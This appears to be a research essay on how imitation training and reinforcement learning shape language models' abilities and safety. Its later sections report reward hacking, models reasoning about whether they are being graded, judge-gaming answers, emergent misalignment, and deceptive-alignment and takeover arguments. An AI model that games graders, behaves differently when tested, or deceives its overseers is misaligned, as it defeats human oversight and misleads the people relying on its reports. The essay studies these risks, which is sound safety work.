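On this evidence, the gaps in generalisation and forgetting mostly disappear once SFT uses enough answers of the kind RL produces, so the log loss alone doesn't make a model memorise. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that SFT students could match an RL-trained teacher with the same architecture.

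But this comparison favours SFT, because Hou and colleagues matched only the number of answers. RL had to learn from attempts by a model that was still improving, while much of the SFT data came from the finished model, which had been trained with RL. The remaining difference is that RL can create useful training data from problems and a way to check answers, whereas SFT needs a demonstrator who can already solve the problems. Rejection sampling also needs only problems and a checker, so in practice it belongs with RL, even though it uses the SFT loss.

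It is less clear how much wrong answers contribute. They made little difference to forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, but Jiang and colleagues cite work by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which training only by penalising wrong answers often matched or beat ordinary RL at reasoning. Chaudhry's task would be a good one for testing this. Rejection sampling with new answers at every step would show how much of GRPO's remaining lead comes from fresh data, and adding negative weights for the wrong answers would show how much they contribute.

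## Does reinforcement learning go beyond what imitation supplied?

In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO doubled the model's accuracy on hard problems. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. RL can reward only answers that the model writes, so it can't reinforce a correct answer to a problem until the model has produced one. Some researchers conclude that RL mostly selects from abilities that pretraining supplied.

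### Counting success over many attempts

To tell new ability from better reliability, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
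| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. If RL only makes a model more reliable, the base model should catch up with the trained model once both have enough attempts at each problem, but if RL adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts they get.

The row of zeros is an idealisation. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so its chance of writing a correct answer is never exactly zero. Nor could a test show that it was zero, since even after 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

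### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They tested base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, along with RL-trained versions of the same models. The tests covered mathematics (including GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva and the 2024 AIME), programming (including LiveCodeBench) and questions about images.

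The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. On 30 AIME problems, with 1,024 attempts at each, a base model solved every problem that its RL-trained version solved and four more.

It may seem odd that training on right answers could make a model solve fewer problems. Suppose that 70% of the problems in a test yield only to algebra and 30% only to a diagram, and that the model can't tell in advance which kind it has. The base model tries algebra in 80% of its attempts. RL pays most for always using algebra, and a model that does so has these scores:

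| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Always algebra | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

RL usually rewards getting a single attempt right, so it can raise pass@1 by reducing variety that only helps over many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites several studies in which RL made models' outputs less varied and often lowered pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of rare solutions to this reduced variety.

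Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. This is the reverse of the usual view that imitation limits what a model can do and RL overcomes that limit. But distillation can teach new reasoning only if the stronger model's solutions contain it, and DeepSeek had used RL to train the model whose solutions were used for the best-known distilled models.

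### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@1,024 would be 64%. A base model could therefore score well on this test at large k with little mathematical ability.

To check whether a base model was reaching correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. GSM8K covers school mathematics, so this is weaker evidence about competition problems. Luck is less likely to explain the programming results, because it is very hard to write a program that passes a full set of tests by chance.

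*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Xumeng Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter score, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a second model judges the reasoning to be right too. By this measure, the RL-trained DAPO model stayed ahead of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. This result depends on the accuracy of the judge, which may be more likely to approve an RL-trained model's reasoning because it is tidier.

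RL has a version of the same weakness, since a verifiable reward usually checks only the final answer. If a model reaches the right number through two errors that cancel, training reinforces both. Such rewards therefore don't ensure that the written reasoning is sound, or even that the answer depended on it (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026).

### Longer training and easier problems

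Most of the RL-trained models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained fairly briefly. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To keep its outputs varied, they penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which they updated periodically. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the original did poorly on. On some mathematics tests where the original already did well, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell.

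A simple calculation suggests why the length of training matters. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and writes 16 answers each time the problem comes up. If the problem comes up once, the model has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. If it comes up 100 times, the chance rises to 80%.

This also limits what ProRL can prove. The original model could fail a problem a few hundred times and still have a success rate of half a percent, in which case RL amplified something rare. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had also already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. ProRL is evidence that RL can take a model far beyond what it could practically do before, but it doesn't isolate what RL can add to pretraining on human text alone.

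A better argument for new ability comes from how skills combine. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes that RL improves simple steps the model can already perform, which then makes long solutions possible. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time. It solves a 20-step problem only about once in a million attempts, but it solves a quarter of two-step problems, which gives RL plenty of correct solutions to reward.

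| | Each step | Two steps | 20 steps | 20 steps, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 25% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| After RL on two-step problems | 95% | 90% | 36% | over 99.9% |

The model has gone from almost always failing 20-step problems to solving them competently, without ever being rewarded on one. RL has made it more reliable at steps it could already do, and it now produces full solutions that nobody would have found by sampling from the base model. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether we count steps or whole problems. The example generously assumes that the model already knows how to chain steps together and that errors at different steps are independent.

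Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward only what the model already does, but that limit applies to a single problem at a single moment, so RL may still add abilities over many rounds. Training on problems the model can solve changes the same parameters it uses for the others, and the changed model makes the next round of attempts. AlphaZero, for example, began with random moves and would have had no realistic chance against a strong player. By playing against itself, it always had an opponent it could sometimes beat.

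Language models need someone to supply the equivalent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* accepts Yue and colleagues' result for standard RL and attributes it to the missing signal, since every attempt fails on the problems that most require new reasoning. It argues that if a curriculum arranges the training problems so that the model can work up to the hard ones, the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. The two 2026 papers are therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements and dispute only the claim that those measurements reveal a limit on RL in general.

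### Coverage: what the first stage has to leave behind

If RL builds on occasional successes, the training before it has to produce a model that succeeds often enough for RL to reinforce those successes. Researchers say such a model has good coverage, meaning that it gives good answers enough probability for repeated sampling to find them.

Fan Chen, Dylan Foster and colleagues (2025) develop the idea for language models in *The Coverage Principle*. They measure how often the demonstrator gives an answer whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more. If this is rare, somewhat more than N samples from the model will usually include an answer as good as the demonstrator's. Suppose a demonstrator solves a problem 90% of the time, and the model gives each correct answer at least a hundredth of the probability the demonstrator gives it. The model's success rate is then at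 least 0.9%, and its pass@256 is at least 90%.

Log loss can be a poor guide to coverage. In the earlier example from Rohatgi and colleagues' argument, Student A makes mistakes on only one prompt in 1,000. If the texts were ten times as long, its average excess loss would rise tenfold, but it would still cover 99.9% of the prompts perfectly. Chen, Foster and colleagues prove that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves log loss, and without the same dependence on length. This supports the usual order of training, because imitation can prepare a model for RL before it produces an accurate copy.

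Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, are less optimistic. They require that, in every state, the clone give each action at least a fixed fraction γ of the demonstrator's probability. A clone with γ = 0.1 may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action.

They show that standard cloning can fail to meet any such requirement. In the simplest setting, the clone takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator did in the data. Suppose the demonstrator takes an essential action 5% of the time in some state, and the data contains 20 visits to that state. There is a 36% chance that the action never appears in the data. If it doesn't, the clone gives it a probability of zero, and RL that relies on the clone's own attempts can never discover what it does.

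Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks with too few demonstrations, this happens at least half the time, and that no amount of practice with the clone then leads to a good policy. Yet before RL, the same clone performs nearly as well as any policy that could be built from the demonstrations.

Adding random actions would restore coverage, but at a cost in performance. Their alternative is to allow for what the recordings leave uncertain. If we start by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely, then an action seen c times in n visits, out of A possible actions, should have the probability

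(c + 1) / (n + A)

With two possible actions and 20 visits, an action that never appeared gets a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, which is close to the true 5%. After 2,000 visits without it, it gets 0.05%. The policy therefore tries unseen actions more often in states with little data and copies the data closely elsewhere. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, before RL, their version of this method performs no worse than standard cloning.

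Wagenmaker and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real robots, and RL worked significantly better from the new starting point. They did not test it on language models, which differ in important ways. A language model never gives an action exactly zero probability, and it can apply what it learned in one context to another. The problem seems more likely to matter in SFT on a few thousand answers than in pretraining on trillions of tokens. They cite several studies of language models in which log loss failed to predict how well later training would go. A lower loss sometimes went with worse results, because the model had become overconfident.

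### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Benchmarks measure whether a model can solve problems that people have already solved, but in autumn 2026 AI systems solved many that people had not.

One result concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each condition involves at most three true-or-false variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm for n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. The paper comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

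Many published results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, and the literature contained no refutation to copy. If Millidge is right about how a model of web text treats open problems, a model that faithfully imitated the 3-SAT literature would have produced more text based on the same assumption.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. OpenAI released a proof of it on October 6, also with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, gave her first impressions in messages that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding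 information, rather than using either of the field's usual codes. She also found that the paper had many irrelevant citations and was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. At least in this case, the model was better than its human sources at the mathematics, which it couldn't have copied from them. It was far worse at exposition, even though it had their writing to copy.

These results refute the claim that a system that began by imitating people can't do better than the people it imitated. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson reported it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title is ironic, since "stochastic parrots" is a 2021 term that dismisses language models as recombining text without understanding it. Days later,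 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the two proofs establish different lower bounds, and Anthropic's is stronger.

As far as anyone can judge so far, the models' results include both recombinations of what they had read and new inventions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another proof in OpenAI's release, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they could lie. The paper containing that proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This resembles the skill generalisation that Abreu and colleagues found hard to produce in a small model. The new code in the Unique Games proof looks more like the skill discovery that they left out of their framework.

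### What the laboratories have published about the method

None of this shows which part of the models' training or use produced these results. Anthropic attributes the 3-SAT algorithm to an "internal Claude research model", and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes its October results to an "internal frontier model". Neither account describes how the model was trained. Both companies use pretraining and RL for the models they sell, so these models very probably had both, but we can't tell from that how much RL they had, on which problems, or what they could do without it.

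More is public about how people used the models. Anthropic reports that Claude produced the 3-SAT algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, although researchers later worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI says its average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from one prompt to one agent.

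Other results involved a much larger search. Anthropic has described how an unreleased Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks. The whole effort took 31 million output tokens. In September OpenAI had set a large group of agents on the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they resolved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion after about 88 hours, and that another model took another 17 hours to write the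 proof in Lean.

Sutton says discovery requires generating many candidates and testing them, but a search also needs good candidates, so it may not deserve all the credit. Suppose that a complete attempt at the 3-SAT problem takes 20,000 tokens. Fourteen million tokens would then allow 700 attempts. If these were independent, the model would need a success rate of about 0.1% per attempt to have an even chance of finding the algorithm, and most mathematicians' success rate was presumably much lower. In a real run, the model can build on its partial results and learn from its failures, so the attempts aren't independent and pass@k is a poor description of how such systems work. The skill of recognising a promising failure could come from pretraining, RL or both.

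Most of OpenAI's October results are less likely to have come from simple trial and error. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing huge numbers of cases, but the remaining 79% are mostly general proofs, for which testing cases isn't enough.

OpenAI also disclosed that the model tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. Full solutions made up 63% of those results, or about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% settled special cases. For the 3-SAT algorithm and the Riemann bound, there is no public count of the other problems the same models failed to solve.

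Human ideas may have contributed more to some results than to others. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes, and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but that it did not answer when he asked whether the model had trained on their sessions. Unless this is known, that proof is weaker evidence about what a model can find without people. People were also still making progress on Unique Games. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

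The laboratories could find out how much each part contributed by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same problems, tools, number of tokens and access to Lean, and then repeating the comparison without the tools. If the base model also found the 3-SAT algorithm when given ten times as many tokens, RL would have reduced the number of tokens needed to find it. If the base model failed even with a thousand times as many, it would be hard to maintain that RL had only selected from what pretraining supplied.

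### Beyond problems with a checker

In all of these cases, a computer could check the result. It is less clear how much RL adds when no program can check it. In September 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's October release, Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers why AI might still not have transformed the world by 2036, and their answers bear on this question (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

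Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but not at much else. He thinks this unlikely, because in practice RL already generalises beyond its training tasks. He is less hopeful about pretraining, which he expects to stay close to its data.

John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought progress could keep stalling on the things models do worst, including judgement and checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times as productive, because the user still has to handle what the model does badly. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, was unsure how far the current combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

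Schulman's concern fits the mathematical results well, since Lean does the checking that a model might do badly. Hou and colleagues' experiment partly supports Millidge, because RL on mathematics also improved their model's other kinds of reasoning. But their tests had answers that a program could mark, so they don't show whether RL would help a model judge which problem is worth working on.

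## Is a model that imitates people safer?

If imitation keeps a model close to what people do, it may also keep the model from doing terrible things that people don't do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

Their main argument is that training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and better training makes poor imitations less likely.

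The part of the argument about control is weaker than the part about extinction. Nobody has ever been able to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it is poor evidence of what people would do with far greater power. History also contains no example of a million copies of one person working at once. An imitator might be safe only because it is no more capable than a person, rather than because its motives are good.

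The conclusion also applies only to extinction, not to fraud or sabotage, and only to models trained purely by imitation. Cohen and Hutter think RL agents that plan over the long term pose a real extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from pure imitators. Most current chatbots and coding agents have been trained with both imitation and RL.

### Six ways an imitator might go wrong

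Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In most of them, part of the network takes control of the rest to pursue its own goals.

| Argument | How it says disaster could happen | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Director (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Good prediction needs a part that decides what to think about, and that part seizes resources to predict better | Its choices have only ever affected a short computation, so it has no reason to consider effects on the outside world |
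| Cartesian Demon (Christiano, 2016) | The model suspects that distant intelligent beings are producing its data, and copies harmful "mistakes" they plant in it | The same explanation without the beings is simpler |
| Simplicity of Optimality (Krueger, 2019) | The model learns to pursue a goal perfectly instead of as a person would | See below |
| Character Destiny (Branwen, 2022) | The model decides it is a character in a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story | A human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works in reality |
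| Rational Subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023) | Simulating human planning requires a planner, which then seeks power | Working out a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out |
| Deceptive Alignment (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | A hidden part of the network imitates well until training ends | See below |

David Krueger observes in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitator of human decisions should learn something like the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter set out the worry in four steps. First, "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". Second, some recorded actions will therefore be easiest to describe as the best way to achieve X. Third, the model will pursue X as well as possible in similar situations. Fourth, doing so usually means taking control of everything that could interfere with X.

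They reject the second and third steps. No recorded action is optimal in the required sense. An optimal planner would take over the world to make sure that a paper was well written, and nobody has ever tried to do that. Even someone who spends hours on the paper's wording behaves quite differently from such a planner. And even if a few actions did look optimal, the model has to fit the rest of the data too. The hypothesis "people act like people" is simpler than "people act like people, except in three situations where they are perfect planners". This reply is convincing for a broad dataset such as web text, but less so for a small fine-tuning set, where few examples contradict a mistaken generalisation.

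The deceptive alignment argument rests on the assumption that training produces a network with two parts: one that predicts what a person would do, and a *subagent* with its own goal. The subagent knows that training will alter it if the network predicts badly, so it lets the first part determine the network's output throughout training, and pursues its goal once the developers release the model. This network fits the data as well as an honest imitator does, so the two can't be distinguished by their loss.

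Cohen and Hutter first answer that the data gives the subagent no reason to hold these beliefs. A part of the model that helps with prediction needs to understand only the computation that produces the next output, not a world that continues after the next parameter update. They then argue that the subagent couldn't protect itself. Its only useful job during training is to approve the predicting part's output. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so training would gradually put the subagent's parameters to better use.

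They admit that the second reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive, especially if the two parts share parameters. The problem with the first reply is that web text includes explanations of how developers train language models. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape later behaviour. Such beliefs can evidently arise in a language model, though this doesn't show that imitation alone produces a subagent that acts on them.

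### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator that will eventually be accurate could still do irreversible harm while learning. Most theory of imitation avoids this problem by assuming that the task restarts, so mistakes have no lasting effects. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops that assumption and describes a learner that queries the demonstrator for what to do when it is uncertain.

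The learner starts with a list of candidate policies, any of which might be the demonstrator's, and gives each one a probability. It updates these probabilities as it watches. At each step it ranks the candidates and keeps those whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then acts as follows:

p(take action a) = the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives to a

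p(ask) = 1 − Σ p(take action a)

Suppose two candidates remain for how a support worker handles a complaint. One gives a refund 60% of the time and refuses 40%, and the other gives a refund 90% of the time and refuses 10%. The learner gives a refund 60% of the time, refuses 10%, and asks the worker the remaining 30%.

If the true policy is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability any of them gives an action is at most the demonstrator's own. Including the cases where the model asks the demonstrator to decide, the total probability of an action is at most (1 + p(ask)) times what it would be if the demonstrator always decided. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has zero probability.

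The learner would be useless if it always asked, so Cohen and colleagues prove that asking becomes rare. With A possible actions and an initial probability w on the true policy, the expected sum of p(ask)³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge.

These guarantees are too loose for practical use. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the limit on how many times the learner asks is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is more steps than anyone could run it for. The learner did far better than this in a small simulation of a travel agency with three fussy clients, where it had about half a million candidates. It asked roughly 490 times while making about 12,000 restaurant recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

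The proofs also need conditions that a developer may not be able to meet. The true policy has to be on the learner's list, which Cohen and colleagues say is infeasible in many cases. The chance that it ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w, so α must be well below w, and they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. The result about unlikely events requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A demonstrator also has to stay available, though it is needed less and less often.

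Developers of language models commonly use a cruder safeguard. During RL, they penalise the model for its KL divergence from the base model, hoping that it won't do anything the base model wouldn't. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail for an advanced agent if the base model only *predicts* what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor is unsure and assigns some probability to actions the person would never take.

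For example, suppose the base model gives a harmful reply a probability of one in 1,000 in some strange situation. A model that always gave that reply there would have a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9. Fixing ten choices between two equally likely words would add as much divergence, and a long answer has thousands of words. An RL agent can therefore seek out unfamiliar situations and exploit them while adding little divergence. The proposed alternative uses the learner that asks for help, under the rule "don't do anything I *mightn't* do".

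### When the copy is imperfect

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an AI is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which is a simple way to rule out most catastrophes. But no realistic system can copy a person exactly, and Christiano shows that the closest available copy may be terrible.

Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over exactly as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot can match the person only when it knocks the blocks over, so it imitates the person best by doing that every time.

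The usual training objectives don't avoid this. On-policy distillation penalises the robot for anything the demonstrator never does, so slow stacking has an infinite penalty, while constant failure has a penalty of log(1/0.05), or 3.0. Under log loss, the robot can't match the successful demonstrations, and it does best on the failed ones by always failing. The user wants slow, successful stacking, but these objectives treat it as an error because they score only the actions, not their purpose.

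Christiano suggests maximising something after all, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. This would let the robot stack slowly, but it would also bring back some of the dangers that copying was supposed to avoid. The example involves a severe mismatch in ability, whereas a large language model can usually write what the people it imitates could. A mismatch is more likely when the model lacks something other than ability that the writer had, such as the support worker's access to the customer's account.

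A model that imitates people imperfectly may make mistakes that people wouldn't. If Yudkowsky is right that predicting people doesn't require thinking like them, a model could match people closely on text like its training data and behave very differently elsewhere.

### When the copy is faithful

A model that imitated people perfectly would have a different problem, because people lie, cheat and make mistakes. If only one reply in 100,000 were seriously deceptive, a service that sent a billion replies a day would send 10,000 deceptive ones. A prompt can also make the model more likely to imitate dishonest speakers, just as it can with experts.

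Some of the text describes AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* explains the worry that a model trained on stories of AI turning against people will learn to expect AIs to behave that way, and then behave that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in the pretraining data affects the model's behaviour, for better or worse. This is a milder version of the Character Destiny argument. Cohen and Hutter's reply, that no human author could write a working plan for world domination, doesn't address this version, because a model can copy a fictional AI's dishonesty without such a plan.

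### Byrnes on why models have been fairly nice

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn as brains do, thinks imitation explains why language models have mostly behaved well so far. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that pretraining turns an observation directly into behaviour. Training a model on kind replies that people wrote in some situation makes it more likely to write one in that situation. By contrast, a person without social instincts who watched someone being kind would learn only that kindness was possible and what resulted from it.

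Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice, nice only until betrayal benefits it, and incoherent or bad-tempered. People who seem nice on the web seldom turn out to be plotting something, so pretraining produces much more real niceness than pretence. RL from human feedback removes most of the incoherent behaviour but can't separate real niceness from pretence, because the two look the same to a rater. RL with verifiable rewards favours whatever succeeds, which he expects to increase the share of pretence. The proportions he gives for the three kinds are illustrative and not based on measurements.

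He also argues that RL has so far contributed only a small part of what models can do. In a made-up example, the chance of writing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from feedback and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement.

Byrnes doesn't expect this protection to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he writes that in practice an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people who achieve them or by searching for actions that bring about its goal. He calls the second method consequentialism. He thinks language models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond human knowledge, and that another kind of AI will. If developers do get language models that far, he thinks it will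 be by adding consequentialism. In both cases he expects an AI that lies and cheats whenever that serves its goal, unless someone first finds a way to prevent it.

A commenter objected that people are consequentialists too, but social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, so a model that imitated how people make discoveries might copy those instincts as well. Byrnes answered that models can imitate someone who knows a subject, or someone who has just begun it, but not the process of learning in between. He imagined sealing millions of models in a box for centuries. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only consequentialism could provide one. The influence of human text would fade as they learned.

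Commenters on Byrnes's later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), questioned whether the size of RL's contribution matters. They argued that pretraining mostly adds facts about the world, while a goal takes very little information to specify, so RL could change a model's goals while changing hardly anything else. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too, since a model that continues "I'm cold" by describing someone putting on a coat will do something similar when it can act. He agreed that nobody can calculate from first principles how quickly RL dilutes the niceness.

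In autumn 2026, language models went well beyond the published literature in at least one field, mathematics, which makes Byrnes's first alternative harder to maintain. If RL was responsible, his argument predicts that the models should also be getting more ruthless.

### Misbehaviour at different stages of training

The clearest evidence to look at is on reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in how the task is scored, instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures reward hacking on a programming test before and after each training stage.

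| Comparison | Less RL | More RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, mostly SFT, and R1-Zero, RL from the base model | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training and after SFT and RL | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT and after further RL | 3% | 17% |

The last row is the clearest evidence because it compares one model before and after one added stage. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, but their later training differed in other ways too. SFT also increased reward hacking in *Countdown-Code*, so part of the rise in the middle row may come from imitation.

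A high rate of shortcuts is not inevitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that very probably had a lot of RL, never took a shortcut in Thaman's main tests. Simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit cut the rate by 88% without reducing success. However, models with rates near zero took more shortcuts when the tasks became more difficult, so their training may have suppressed shortcuts only on tasks they could manage without them.

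*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines models that reason about how they are being tested or graded. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused RL, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. Schoen and colleagues also found that, in a toy environment, the model increasingly followed hints about the reward over direct instructions.

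Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gave models opposing beliefs about what a grader wanted and checked whether their behaviour followed. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33%. After RL that deliberately taught the model to reward-hack, the shift was 86%. This shows that RL can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader wants, but it doesn't show how much ordinary RL has this effect.

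The kind of imitation used before RL can greatly affect how a model behaves afterward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for RL on science questions, where a judge model scored answers against a list of requirements. One version began with SFT on answers a teacher had written to satisfy the list, and the other began with on-policy distillation. After 600 steps of RL, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers and 1.7% of the second's, typically for claiming to meet the requirements. When the judge stopped giving credit for such claims alone, the first version's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed.

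### Broad misbehaviour from narrow imitation

SFT can also cause serious misbehaviour without further RL. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with undisclosed security flaws. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the model then gave harmful replies to ordinary, unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later teams produced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as finance.

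The mixture of speakers suggests an explanation. Suppose that 1% of speakers are malicious and would hide a flaw in their code half the time, while everyone else would do so 1% of the time. One example with a hidden flaw raises the probability that the speaker is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this exact calculation, but it may push the model towards imitating the kind of person who would write such code. The broad explanation, that the speaker is malicious, is simpler than the narrow one the developers had in mind, and a small dataset contains little evidence against it.

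On this account, imitation protects people only while the model imitates someone decent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this, since both SFT on bad advice and RL that rewarded it made models misbehave broadly. Reward hacking on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misbehaviour, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Thaman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to reward-hack during RL then misbehaved more widely, so researchers can't treat reward hacking as a contained problem.

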